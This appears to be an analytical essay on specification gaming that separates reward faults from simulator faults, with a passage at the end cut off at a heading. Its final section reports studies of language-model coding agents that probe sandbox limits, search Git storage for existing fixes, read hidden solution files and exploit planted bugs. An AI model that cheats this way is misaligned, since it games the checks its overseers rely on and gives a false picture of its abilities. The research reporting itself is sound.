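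It also helps to reproduce the exploit with a short script. If a few hand-written commands earn the same undeserved score, the training algorithm isn't needed to explain it, and the engineer has a test to repeat after each attempted repair. The engineer still can't tell from the script which fault is responsible, because it is as easy to script a reward exploit, such as circling a lagoon, as a physics exploit, such as wiggling up a wall. Failure to reproduce the exploit means little, since some exploits need a precise angle or rhythm.

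RoboTwin, the benchmark with the basket task, runs a scripted demonstration before it tests a policy. The script is given the objects' exact positions and uses no learned policy, so its failures can't be blamed on one. It failed in 22 starting scenes, and in 16 of them the simulator had thrown the can out. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 22 scenes with a limit on the separation speed, 13 succeeded.

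### The nearest thing to a measurement

No published study seems to measure how often people blame famous exploits on the wrong fault. Zhou and colleagues come closest, by measuring how often a benchmark counts an episode against the policy when the simulator misbehaved. They ran a robot-control model called LingBot-VA on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. In five of them, the robot puts objects into thin-walled containers, and 40 of the 44 failures on these tasks contained a contact error, compared with 12 of the 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. For a second model, HyVLA, the figures were 6 of 10 on the container tasks and none of 38 on six other tasks.

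An episode that failed with a contact error might have failed without it. The errors also occurred in 19 successful episodes and could help the robot, since a can thrown out of the basket sometimes landed back inside. LingBot-VA's reported success rate on the container tasks was 83.1 percent. Without the errors, it could have been anywhere from 75.8 percent, if every affected episode had failed, to 98.5 percent, if every one had succeeded. Replaying the recorded actions with the separation limit gives 87.3 percent.

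Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts to a fixed threshold in PhysX. After they lowered the threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and no contact errors appeared. This attribution is about as well supported as one can be, because it rests on a recorded episode, an exact replay and a specific number in the code.

But these robots lost points to a bug rather than gaining from it, so we can't infer anything about the famous exploits from the percentages. Most of those exploits are known from short descriptions and videos, without the recorded actions needed to replay them. The best substitute for a replay is to count what the descriptions mention.

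### Counting the entries in Krakovna's list

The best-known collection is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna started in 2018. It is the source of the figure of around 60 examples in DeepMind's post on specification gaming. The count below uses two unofficial copies. The newer copy, confusingly headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries and no date, but its latest examples are from 2023. The older copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the latest from 2021, and fuller descriptions.

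An entry counts if either copy attributes the behaviour to an error in the program that computes the world, such as a physics engine, an emulator, a game or a learned model. An entry is doubtful if the copies disagree, if the error may have affected only the score, or if the description suggests such an error without naming one.

Thirteen entries clearly qualify. Seven are familiar: Sims's clapping and twitching creatures, the soft robots that sank into the floor, the sliding robot, the hide-and-seek agents, NERO's wall climbers and the agent trained in the Doom model. In the other six:

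- a creature that was supposed to stick to a ceiling escapes through it
- a search for stable arrangements of carbon puts all the atoms in the same place
- planners choose routes through the worst-modelled parts of a learned world
- an agent stays in a treasure room in the game Montezuma's Revenge that it should have had to leave
- a program makes an opposing hockey player vanish
- an agent triggers a bug in the game Qbert that is worth almost a million points

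Another ten are doubtful.

| Entry | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | The overflow probably affected the recorded force, not the motion |
| Suffocating creatures | Only the newer copy mentions a bug, and it seems to have mixed up two entries |
| Spinning Half Cheetah | The copies disagree about whether a numerical overflow was the cause or the result |
| Reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge | The older copy notes that this may be an intended feature |
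| Superweapons in Elite Dangerous | A networking fault merged weapons, and it isn't clear that anything was learning |
| Wall sensor | The bug may have affected only the sensor reading |
| Sonic | The agent slips through walls, but neither copy calls this a bug |
| Crashing a strategy game | The crash itself gave the programs their advantage |
| Tic-tac-toe memory bomb | The opponents' programs crashed, not the game |
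| Indolent cannibals | Giving birth cost no energy, which is an unrealistic rule but not a bug |

The count is therefore between 13 and 23 of the 69 entries, or roughly 19 to 33 percent. Adding to the 13 only the doubtful entries with an error named in at least one copy (the first six in the table) gives 19 entries. All 23 appear in both copies, so the proportion fell when the newer copy added nine cases, six of which involve language models. People contributed these examples because they were striking, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often each fault occurs in ordinary research.

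The newer copy also gives most entries an "intended goal" and a "misspecified goal". For the boat race, these are different goals. The intended goal is to win by moving quickly along the track, and the misspecified goal is to hit the reward blocks. For Sims's clapping creatures, both goals are to maximise jumping height, and the misspecified goal only adds where the jumping happens, "in a physics simulator".

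Nine of the 13 clear entries follow this pattern with minor differences in wording, as do at least three doubtful ones. For instance, the hide-and-seek agents were supposed to win "within the laws of physics" but instead won in a physics simulator. The format may explain this, since contributors have to fill in the column even when the reward was fine.

Three of the other four clear entries do give a different goal, and in these the reward may also be at fault. The ceiling creature earned its score from its average height. Fixing the physics would have kept it below the ceiling, and rewarding contact with the ceiling would have made escape worthless, so this looks like a mixed exploit. The treasure room also looks mixed, because the agent earned points for treasure when the intended goal was to complete every level. In Qbert, the bug may be in the scoring itself. The remaining entry, on the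 Doom model, gives no goals in this copy. A description that names a bug is therefore good evidence of a fault in the program, but it doesn't show that the reward was right.

### Including a case and blaming the objective

Simulator exploits can correctly be listed as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include them and treat simulator bugs as a separate class. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), a paper on language models, lists the sliding robot alongside the racing boat and says that the robot exploited simulator bugs. It defines specification gaming as earning high reward without completing the intended task. Both cases fit that definition, which doesn't require the reward to be at fault.

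The introduction to Krakovna's list says that gaming occurs "when the objective is poorly specified" and gives hacked reward functions and gamed fitness functions as examples. Applying this explanation to every entry would be wrong for most or all of the nine entries (about one in eight) whose misspecified goal only adds a location to the intended goal. The sliding robot is the least certain of the nine, since its designer may have cared about walking as well as speed. The introduction dates from 2018, two years before the DeepMind post set out the broader definition, but it is still in the newer copy of the list.

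Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make the same connection more explicitly in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's actual preferences, and they write that agents sometimes exploit "subtle misspecifications such as bugs in their training environments".

This is defensible, because when a creature twitches its way to an impossible speed, the function rewards something its designer doesn't want, which meets Ngo and colleagues' definition of a misspecified reward. But by that definition, nearly every dynamics exploit would count as reward misspecification. Sims did want fast swimmers. He objected to these ones because their speed came from errors in the simulator, and a reward function could exclude them only by detecting those errors. Ngo and colleagues themselves separate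 the two faults later in the paper. They describe an agent that plans with one learned model of what happens next and another of the reward, and point out that if the reward model is biased, improving the other model could make the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

The clearest misattribution is in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It gives robots that wiggle up walls or surf on boxes as examples of specification gaming, and explains that specification is hard because designers have to write an objective function that is only a simplified proxy for what they want. This explains the racing boat, the brief's first example, but not the wall climbers, whose designers wanted them to get past the walls and rewarded them for it. The broad definition of specification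 gaming doesn't apply here, because an endnote excludes other senses of "specification", such as those covering other parts of the design and training process.

This affects Rudner and Toner's advice that policymakers ask what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour it could encourage. Neither question would uncover a bad simulator. They do say that simulator exploits usually become obvious well before deployment and matter less to high-level decision-makers. That is fair for a robot climbing a wall, but less reassuring for the ANYmal policies, which hardly ever fell until the researchers ran them somewhere else, or for RoboTwin, where the contact error lasts a single physics step and occurs between two video frames.

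Two papers from 2026 make smaller versions of the mistake. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* says that people typically address specification gaming by refining the objective. That may be true of most cases, but it isn't how Sims repaired his swimmers or how NERO's developers dealt with wall climbing. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* cites the DeepMind post as evidence that agents exploiting a literal reward specification are well documented, but doesn't mention that the post puts simulator bugs in a separate class. Both papers make these remarks as background, and neither misdiagnoses a particular case.

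### Blaming physics that may be fine

The opposite mistake happens too. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues searched for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move. They classified the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that values near zero were impossible. They also removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the robot's torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over and slid on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

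Dharna and colleagues group the humanoid with the hide-and-seek tricks and write that in both cases the agent exploited bugs in the physics engine, but they don't identify a bug in the humanoid's case. People can also shuffle along the floor on their hips, and a real robot might manage it if its joints were strong enough. The simulated floor may have been too slippery, but someone would have to check the contact forces to find out. If the physics was sound, the shuffling is a reward exploit if Batra and colleagues wanted walking, and not an exploit if they only wanted to see what the search would find. They describe removing the rule to see what would happen, which suggests the latter.

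Sims's tall creatures, which gained speed by falling over, could easily be misread in the same way. Krakovna's list labels seven entries "evolved creatures", and four of these clearly involve a physics error, so a reader might mistake the label for a diagnosis when it only describes the kind of agent. The falling creatures didn't need a bug to gain speed. If a uniform pole of length $L$ topples without slipping at its base, its tip hits the ground at $\sqrt{3gL}$, which is about 12 metres per second for a five-metre pole. The list correctly gives the intended goal as fast locomotion and the misspecified goal as velocity.

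The two copies even give cause and effect in opposite orders for one case, the Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that learned to spin. According to the older copy, the algorithm exploited a reward for maximum forward velocity, "resulting in overflow error", but according to the newer one, it exploited an overflow error to reach high speed. If the recorded actions still exist, replaying them with a number format too large to overflow would show which account is right.

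## Which repairs work for each fault?

An engineer who knows which fault an exploit depends on can usually apply a standard repair. Most repairs change either the reward or the dynamics, but not both. The robot with the crate, for example, could carry the crate around the wall, clip it through the wall, press the sensor, or wedge the crate inside the wall so that a corner touched the sensor. With both faults present, it learned to wedge the crate.

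| Repair | What the robot learns next | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the measure to check where the crate is | Clip | Someone has to find the loophole |
| Make any extra rewards potential-based | Wedge | Helps only if the extra rewards were the fault |
| Learn the reward from people's comparisons | Clip, if people judge only where the crate ends up | People's time |
| Patch the physics engine | Press | Someone has to find the faulty code |
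| Fit the simulator to real data | Press, if the fit makes walls solid | Measurements, often repeated for each simulator |
| Vary the simulator's parameters | Press, if walls are solid in over a fifth of episodes | Cautious policies |
| Retrain a learned model on real experience | Press | Time and wear on a real robot |

No row ends with the robot carrying the crate, because no single repair fixes both faults.

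Potential-based shaping helps least with wrong physics because it never changes which policy is best, whether the simulator is faulty or accurate. It could have prevented the boat in CoastRunners from circling, since the extra points caused that behavior, but it would preserve any exploit that comes from the physics.

Learning from comparisons is useful when nobody can write the measure down. People watch pairs of recordings and choose the better one, and a program fits a reward function that gives the chosen recordings higher totals. The recordings still come from the simulator, so any errors in its physics remain.

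### What better physics costs

To fit a simulator to a robot, engineers have to measure properties such as the friction in the robot's joints and the delay in its controls. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) describes this work for Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. Simulators differ in how they solve the equations of motion, so values tuned for one may be wrong for another. A team that has tuned one simulator thoroughly often lacks the resources to tune a second, so its research is limited to what the first can do.

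Domain randomization avoids the need for exact parameter values by drawing quantities such as mass and friction from a range for each training episode. A policy that depends on one particular value then does badly on average. Evolutionary roboticists added noise to simulators for much the same reason in the 1990s, and engineers have since used domain randomization to train racing drones and walking robots that work in the real world.

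However, a policy trained to handle every floor may be too careful for the real one. Suppose a fast gait scores 10 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery floor, where the robot falls, while a shuffle scores 6 on both. If half the simulated floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 5, so the robot learns the shuffle. If the real floor has good grip, the robot then scores 4 points less than it would have with the fast gait.

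Morgenstein and colleagues argue that this has happened in practice. They write that excessive randomization is now known to make policies conservative and has been replaced by more careful measurement. They rely on earlier work with two-legged robots for the first claim and don't measure the effect themselves. The second claim is doubtful, because Frauenknecht and colleagues, also writing in 2026, still call training in a randomized simulator the common approach. They agree, though, that it is tedious to find ranges that make a policy robust without making it overly conservative.

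Morgenstein and colleagues also argue that accurate physics can hinder learning. A robot learns partly by trying random joint positions, and a heavy robot needs stiff control to reach them against gravity. If every length doubles, the robot's weight increases by a factor of 8 and the stiffness it needs by a factor of 16, but its motors' torque increases only by a factor of 8. Random exploration therefore reaches the motors' limits much sooner.

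To solve this, they first trained Apollo in a simulator with no joint friction, no delays and no limits on torque or speed. They then trained a second policy to imitate the resulting motion in an accurate simulator, and that policy worked on the real robot without further training. The second stage should filter out motions that are possible only with unlimited motors, because the second policy can't reproduce them. This is a reasonable use of deliberately wrong physics, but the case study covers one robot and doesn't compare the result with a policy trained in the accurate simulator from the start.

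Retraining on real experience avoids building a simulator by hand. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe how researchers did this with the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that easily falls over. The robot drove under its current policy, the researchers retrained a learned model on the new data, and a computing cluster trained the next policy inside that model. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans using an engineer's equations. If the reward were a bad measure of driving, the same loop would still make the robot just as good at earning it.

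### Adding the physics to the reward

A change to the reward can also compensate for missing physics, as the penalty for leaving the play area did in hide-and-seek. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method that trains the agent in the faulty simulator but corrects the reward so that the agent avoids events that would be unlikely in the target world.

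The derivation starts with the sequences of states and actions, called trajectories, that we would like the agent to produce. These should be likely under the target dynamics $T$ and earn a high reward $r$:

$$p(\tau) \propto I(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The agent actually practises in the simulator, with dynamics $\hat T$, so its policy $\pi$ produces trajectories with probability

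$$q(\tau) = I(s_0)\prod_t \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

We want $q$ to be as close to $p$ as possible. A standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log q - \log p$ over the trajectories that the agent produces. The starting probabilities cancel, the products become sums, and minimizing the gap is the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \log T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

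The last term rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, which is a common addition in reinforcement learning. The two terms in the middle are the correction:

$$\Delta r = \log T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The correction is zero for an event that is equally likely in the simulator and the target world, and a penalty for one that is common in the simulator but rare in the target world.

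Suppose a push sends the crate through the wall 90 percent of the time in the simulator, but only once in a thousand pushes in the real world, where the wall has a loose panel. When the crate goes through, the correction is $\ln(0.001/0.9) \approx -6.8$. When the wall stops it, the correction is $\ln(0.999/0.1) \approx +2.3$, because that event is too rare in the simulator. The average correction over simulated pushes is about −5.9.

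Clipping earned 9 points when it worked, or 8.1 on average with these odds, so its corrected score is about 2.2. Carrying the crate still scores 6 because the route around the wall is the same in both worlds, so the robot now prefers carrying to clipping.

The corrected score mixes points with logarithms of probabilities, so it depends on the size of the points. It does not estimate clipping's real-world value, which is about 0.009. If the designers multiplied every reward by 10, clipping would score about 75 after the correction and carrying would score 60, so the robot would go back to clipping. Eysenbach and colleagues mention that one could adjust the weight of the correction but leave this for future work.

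### Estimating the correction from data

The two probabilities are usually unknown, so DARC, a method by Eysenbach and colleagues, estimates their ratio with two classifiers. Each classifier predicts whether a piece of data came from the simulator or the target world. The first takes the state, the action and the next state as input, and the second takes only the state and the action.

Suppose the data contain ten simulated pushes against the wall for every real one. The second classifier should put the odds of "real" at 1 to 10. The first classifier also sees the crate go through the wall, which is 900 times more likely in the simulator, so it should put the odds at 1 to 9,000. Subtracting the logarithms gives the correction:

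$$\ln\tfrac{1}{9000} - \ln\tfrac{1}{10} \approx -9.1 + 2.3 = -6.8$$

Without the second classifier, the robot would receive a penalty of 2.3 even for an ordinary push that has the same effect in both worlds, because most of the data are simulated. When Eysenbach and colleagues left this classifier out, performance fell considerably.

DARC was tested on simulated robots, with one simulation as the practice world and another as the target. In three of the four main tasks, one of the robot's joints worked in the practice world but was disabled in the target world. In the fourth, the target world contained an obstacle that was missing from the practice world. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat an agent trained directly in the target world, with 5 to 10 times less experience there. However, on two of the tasks, continuing to train an ordinary policy in the target world worked about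 as well as DARC.

One of these experiments also shows a dynamics exploit developing. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a robot arm without the correction for the first 100,000 steps, but recorded what the correction would have been. It became steadily more negative as the arm learned to use the joint that would not work in the target world. After they added the correction to the reward, it rose again, reaching zero after about a million steps. An engineer with some data from the target world could monitor this quantity without training on it.

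### When the correction fails

DARC assumes that anything that can happen in the target world can also happen in the simulator. It can discourage an agent from relying on events that happen only in the simulator, but it can't supply events the simulator lacks. If simulated crates always pass through the wall, the robot can't practise behaviour that needs a solid one, such as bracing a crate against it. Eysenbach and colleagues call this need for varied simulated outcomes the method's main limitation, and suggest adding noise to the simulator. DARC still did well on the obstacle task, which broke the assumption because only the target world had anything to bounce off.

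Their guarantee also requires the best policy for the target world to earn a similar reward in the simulator. The robots with a disabled joint fit this condition well, because a policy that avoids the joint works in both worlds. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the reverse in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, with a broken robot in the simulator and an intact one in the target world. The best target policy may then depend on a movement that does nothing in the simulator.

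DARC's policies lost performance when Guo and colleagues moved them to the target world. In the simulator, their trajectories looked like good target trajectories, but the same actions led to different states under the target dynamics. More training or more target data didn't solve this. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a second policy to reproduce the sequence of states, using whatever actions the target dynamics require. This worked better than DARC alone on four simulated robots.

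### Penalties for what a model doesn't know

The classifiers need data from the target world for the kinds of behaviour the agent is trying. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't collect data beyond a fixed set of recordings. Researchers can train a model on the recordings, but a policy may then exploit the model in situations the recordings don't cover. Two methods from 2020 add a penalty based on the model's uncertainty.

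Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the model's uncertainty $u$ from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

They justify this with an exact formula for how far the model overestimates a policy. Let $V(s')$ be the value of continuing with the policy from state $s'$ in the real world. Let $G(s,a)$ be the average of $V(s')$ over the model's predictions minus its average over what really happens. With the visit counts $F$ from earlier,

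$$J_{\hat T}(\pi) - J_T(\pi) = \gamma\sum_{s,a} F^\pi_{\hat T}(s,a)\,G(s,a)$$

The error from each wrong prediction is therefore the difference in value between where the model puts the agent and where the agent would really be. Computing $G$ requires knowing the real world. But if $G$ is at most $c\,u(s,a)$ for some constant $c$, then subtracting $\gamma c\,u(s,a)$ at each step (so $\lambda = \gamma c$) makes the model's score a lower bound on the real one.

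The guaranteed version is extremely strict. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, two states can differ in value by up to 100, so $\lambda$ is 99. If the model's predictions could be off by a total variation distance of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.99 per step, and a policy that earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step would be left with only 0.01 per step.

In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by hand and replace the guaranteed $u$ with an estimate. They train several networks that each predict a range of outcomes, and use the widest range. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO-style penalties as typically measuring disagreement between networks, which reflects a lack of data. The estimate in the original paper also includes real randomness, so it would penalize a coin toss even if the model had been trained on a million tosses.

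*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four networks and compares their predictions for the next state. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the agent moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and loses $\kappa$ points per step. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches HALT loses a discounted total of 100 points, so a shortcut through unfamiliar states is rarely worthwhile. MOReL therefore changes the dynamics as well as the reward. Yu and colleagues point out that their gradual penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

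Both methods reduced exploitation in tests on simulated robots. Yu and colleagues had recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and wanted it to run at an angle of 30 degrees. With the penalty, the robot scored 2,531 on average on the new task, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run. The comparable method without the penalty scored 14. In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, policies trained without the safeguard improved at first and then often got worse after a few hundred updates. With the safeguard, learning was steadier, and the score in the model never rose far above the real score.

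The penalties don't always help. On recordings of a one-legged hopper that mixed expert and mediocre runs, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The version without the penalty scored 56, and copying the recorded actions scored 112. The quality of the recordings also limits how well cautious methods perform. MOReL's hopper scored 3,642 when it learned from a partly trained policy's runs, but 2,354 when it learned from random ones. More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty for real robots.

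A penalty for uncertainty also needs a model that produces a measure of uncertainty. The engine behind Karl Sims's twitching swimmers computed a single result at each step, so repeated runs would have produced the same error. DARC could in principle work with such an engine if a slower, more accurate simulator served as the target world.

### Physics in the reward is not a better objective

All three methods change the reward, but the terms they add contain information about how the world works or where a model may be wrong, not about what the designers want. Their success is therefore not evidence that a better objective prevents dynamics exploits.

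In the crate example, pressing the sensor works the same way in the simulator and the real world, so DARC's correction for it is zero and pressing keeps its 8 points. With the same odds as before for pushing a crate into the wall, wedging falls to about 3.1 points and clipping to 2.2. The robot therefore learns to press the sensor, as it would if someone had repaired the walls. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't discourage pressing either, if the recordings included enough of it for the model to predict it well.

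The papers also separate wrong physics from wrong reward. Eysenbach et al. assume that both worlds share one reward function. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward. MOPO's working version does learn to predict rewards, but from the recordings, so it would reproduce a badly chosen reward. Yu et al. and Kidambi et al. both list reward design as a remaining problem.

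One experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues may look like a counterexample. They gave a simulated humanoid no task reward. In the practice world, every episode lasted 300 steps, while in the target world an episode ended as soon as the humanoid fell. With DARC, the humanoid learned to stay standing for nearly the whole episode. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that safety may emerge this way without a reward designed for it.

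However, whoever wrote the rule for ending an episode had already decided that falling was bad. DARC treats that rule as part of the dynamics and penalizes the humanoid for continuing after a fall, because episodes in the target world end when it falls. If they had ended whenever the humanoid stood up, the same method would have taught it to stay down.

DARC's correction also differs from the reward in Proposition 3 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which depends on two policies chosen in advance. DARC doesn't require those policies, but it does require data about the target world, the same data an engineer would use to repair the simulator directly.

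### Asking people about realism

Human judgements can repair the reward or the dynamics, depending on what people are asked. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze. A learned model produces two imagined runs, called rollouts, with the same start and goal. One takes seven steps along the corridors, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall.

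A person asked which rollout does the task better may well choose the shorter one. A reward fitted to that answer would favour passing through walls and reinforce the exploit. If asked which rollout is more realistic, the same person would probably choose the longer one, and that answer can be used to correct the model. This argument rests on an example, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues didn't put the two questions to real people. But the risk is practical, because an existing method they describe, Sim-OPRL, collects people's preferences over simulated rollouts and uses them only to learn a reward, leaving the dynamics unchanged.

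The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score between two rollouts $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ into the probability that a person prefers the first. For learning a reward, the score is the total reward. Bhamidipaty and colleagues replace it with the logarithm of the probability that the learned model gives to the rollout:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

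Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to an agent passing through a wall and 0.2 to the wall stopping it. For this single step, the formula gives a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.8) = 0.2$ that a person will find the solid wall more realistic. If the person chooses the solid wall, training raises the probability of that outcome relative to the other. The label changes the model's physics directly, without using a reward.

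RENEW chooses its questions by looking for places where several networks disagree, and it tries to repair those places. MOPO and MOReL instead use uncertainty to keep the agent away from them, which also keeps it from discovering anything useful there.

To test this, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained each network on 500 recorded moves in a maze and then added 1,600 comparison labels. They measured the percentage of moves the model predicted correctly and compared RENEW with a version that chose its questions uniformly. The figures are averages over ten runs with 95 percent confidence intervals.

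| Maze size | Before labels | Uniform questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 ± 3.6 | 89.7 ± 3.5 | 96.5 ± 1.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 ± 2.1 | 93.2 ± 2.4 | 97.2 ± 1.4 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 ± 2.8 | 92.3 ± 1.7 | 94.4 ± 1.6 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 ± 2.0 | 93.2 ± 2.3 | 94.9 ± 1.3 |

Labels about realism clearly improved the model at every size. The advantage of choosing the questions carefully is less certain in the two larger mazes, where the intervals overlap. In two continuous control tasks, choosing questions uniformly did better than RENEW at one setting, possibly because disagreement between networks is a noisier guide to error there.

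The labels came from a synthetic oracle, a program that knew the true next state and preferred whichever prediction was closer to it. The experiment shows that correct answers about realism can repair a model, but not that people would give correct answers. People should be reliable about walls, but much less so about the contact error in the RoboTwin benchmark, which happened between two video frames. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say they aim only at coarse, obvious violations.

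Teaching physics through comparisons also takes a lot of labeling time. Models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained from scratch with uniform questions needed around a million labels to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded moves. At ten seconds per label, that would take one person almost 2,800 hours. The 1,600 labels in the maze test would take about four and a half hours, which seems reasonable when recordings are dangerous or impossible to collect.

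The test measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but nobody trained an agent in the repaired mazes to see whether it still went through walls. A 20 × 20 maze has up to 1,600 combinations of square and move, so an accuracy of 94.9 percent could leave about 80 wrong predictions, and an agent may need only one in the right place to exploit the maze.

RENEW does not fix the reward fault either. A robot pressing a sensor looks realistic, so someone judging realism has no reason to object to it. To repair both faults with human judgements, designers would have to ask about realism and the task separately, and use the answers to train different parts of the system. Asking about realism first would make sense, because a preference between two impossible rollouts reveals little about what people want in the real world.

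## Does the distinction hold for language-model agents?

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs its output as commands and returns the results to it. The agent can then edit files, run software and sometimes use the internet. Companies train these agents by reinforcement learning too, often on programming tasks, so the environment or the reward can be wrong even though there is no physics.

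For a language-model agent, the state is whatever is on the disk, the programs that are running and anything the agent can reach over the network. An action is a command. The operating system computes the next state, and its permissions determine which commands take effect. It makes almost none of the numerical errors that physics engines make, because operations such as copying a file are exact. Instead, the environment is wrong when it allows something that the intended setting would not, such as downloading the answer. An answer left on the disk is an error in the starting state rather than the dynamics, but we can treat the two together because the environment supplies both and the repair is similar.

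This happens in programming tasks, which researchers usually build from bugs already fixed in a public project. They rewind the project's repository, which holds the code and its saved versions (commits), to a commit before the fix. The agent gets a description of the bug, and its reward depends on hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it.

However, in Git, the standard software for managing repositories, rewinding a repository only changes which commit is current. Later commits can stay on the disk until a cleanup deletes them, so the official fix may still be there. A programmer facing a new bug has no such fix to find, because nobody has written it yet.

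### Searching for a fix that already exists

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents look for such leftovers. Ten of the 20 tasks came from Linux, five from the video software FFmpeg and five from the compiler project LLVM. Eight models from Chinese developers attempted each task three times, and Gui ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

Gui had deleted the later commits, blocked the network and let the agents read files but not change them. There was no answer to find, so the study counts attempts to recover a fix, not successes. Gui sorted the attempts into three levels of severity:

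- looking for later commits through ordinary version-control commands, or trying to download the fix
- searching Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to any more
- searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox

Nearly every model tried at least one of these, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Both MiniMax models did so on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code's only flagged action on those ten tasks was a package lookup that Gui considers ordinary engineering, and the same is true of Claude on all 20 tasks.

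Gui also reports that harder tasks drew more attempts. The two tasks without any were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for an image format, which sound easy. But Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between runs, and a task that every run failed would have no variation.

If the later commits had still been there, we could have tested whether the fault was in the reward or the environment by correcting one at a time, as with the simulators. If we delete the commits and keep the tests, the search finds nothing and earns no reward. Gui cites some evidence for this from real scores, in an analysis by the coding company Cursor. Most of one leading model's successes came from recovering the existing fix, and sealing off the history and the web substantially lowered its score.

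If we instead keep the commits and write better tests, a copied fix should still pass, because it is the fix the project's programmers accepted. Copying is therefore a dynamics exploit if the designers want working code and let the environment determine the method. If they also want the agent to work out the fix itself, the intended reward gives copying a low score even with the commits present, and the exploit is mixed. The sliding robot example had the same ambiguity. The first reading seems more natural for training, since the designers want an agent that can fix new bugs, which have no existing fix to copy.

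Fixes that an agent remembers from training are harder to classify. One of Gui's agents, GLM-5.3 Flash, recalled the official fix to a video decoder from its training data and then tried to download the code to check it. Gui counts recalling a fix as honest work and downloading it as cheating. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, count both as shortcuts. Cleaning the repository won't remove a fix from the model's memory, and better tests will still accept a correct fix wherever it came from. To prevent recall, the designers would have to use a bug that nobody had fixed when the model was trained.

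Ludwig and colleagues also found that telling agents to construct original solutions sharply reduced shortcuts, with little effect on their ability to solve problems. The instruction changes neither the reward nor the environment, so some agents may have been treating shortcuts as permitted because nobody had ruled them out. Ludwig and colleagues still recommend isolating agents, because they may not follow the instruction.

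### Changing the environment but not the reward

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) isolated the environment's contribution more directly. It took text games such as Wordle and gave the agent files to explore alongside the game. Some of the files offered a way to cheat, such as a hidden copy of the solution or source code with a deliberate bug. In the paper's formal description, the reward function stays the same, and only the available actions, observations and transitions change.

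Across 12 models, agents read the hidden solution in an average of 12.7 percent of trials, each a series of three games, and exploited the planted bug in 34.8 percent. The two rates could differ widely for the same model. GPT-5.4, for example, never read the solution but exploited the bug in 28 percent of trials. Reading the solution counts as a hack even if the agent doesn't use it, so the first figure measures willingness to look rather than points gained.

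Roth and colleagues also made the same games harder, for example by adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. Most models hacked more as the games got harder, which supports Gui's finding with a better measure of difficulty. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them.

These results are the closest equivalent to planting a bug in a physics engine and waiting to see who finds it. The opportunity to cheat came from the added files, since the original game had no solution file to read. (The case is less clear for any planted bug that affects how the game decides who has won, because that would also change the scoring.)

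### Tests that accept a wrong fix

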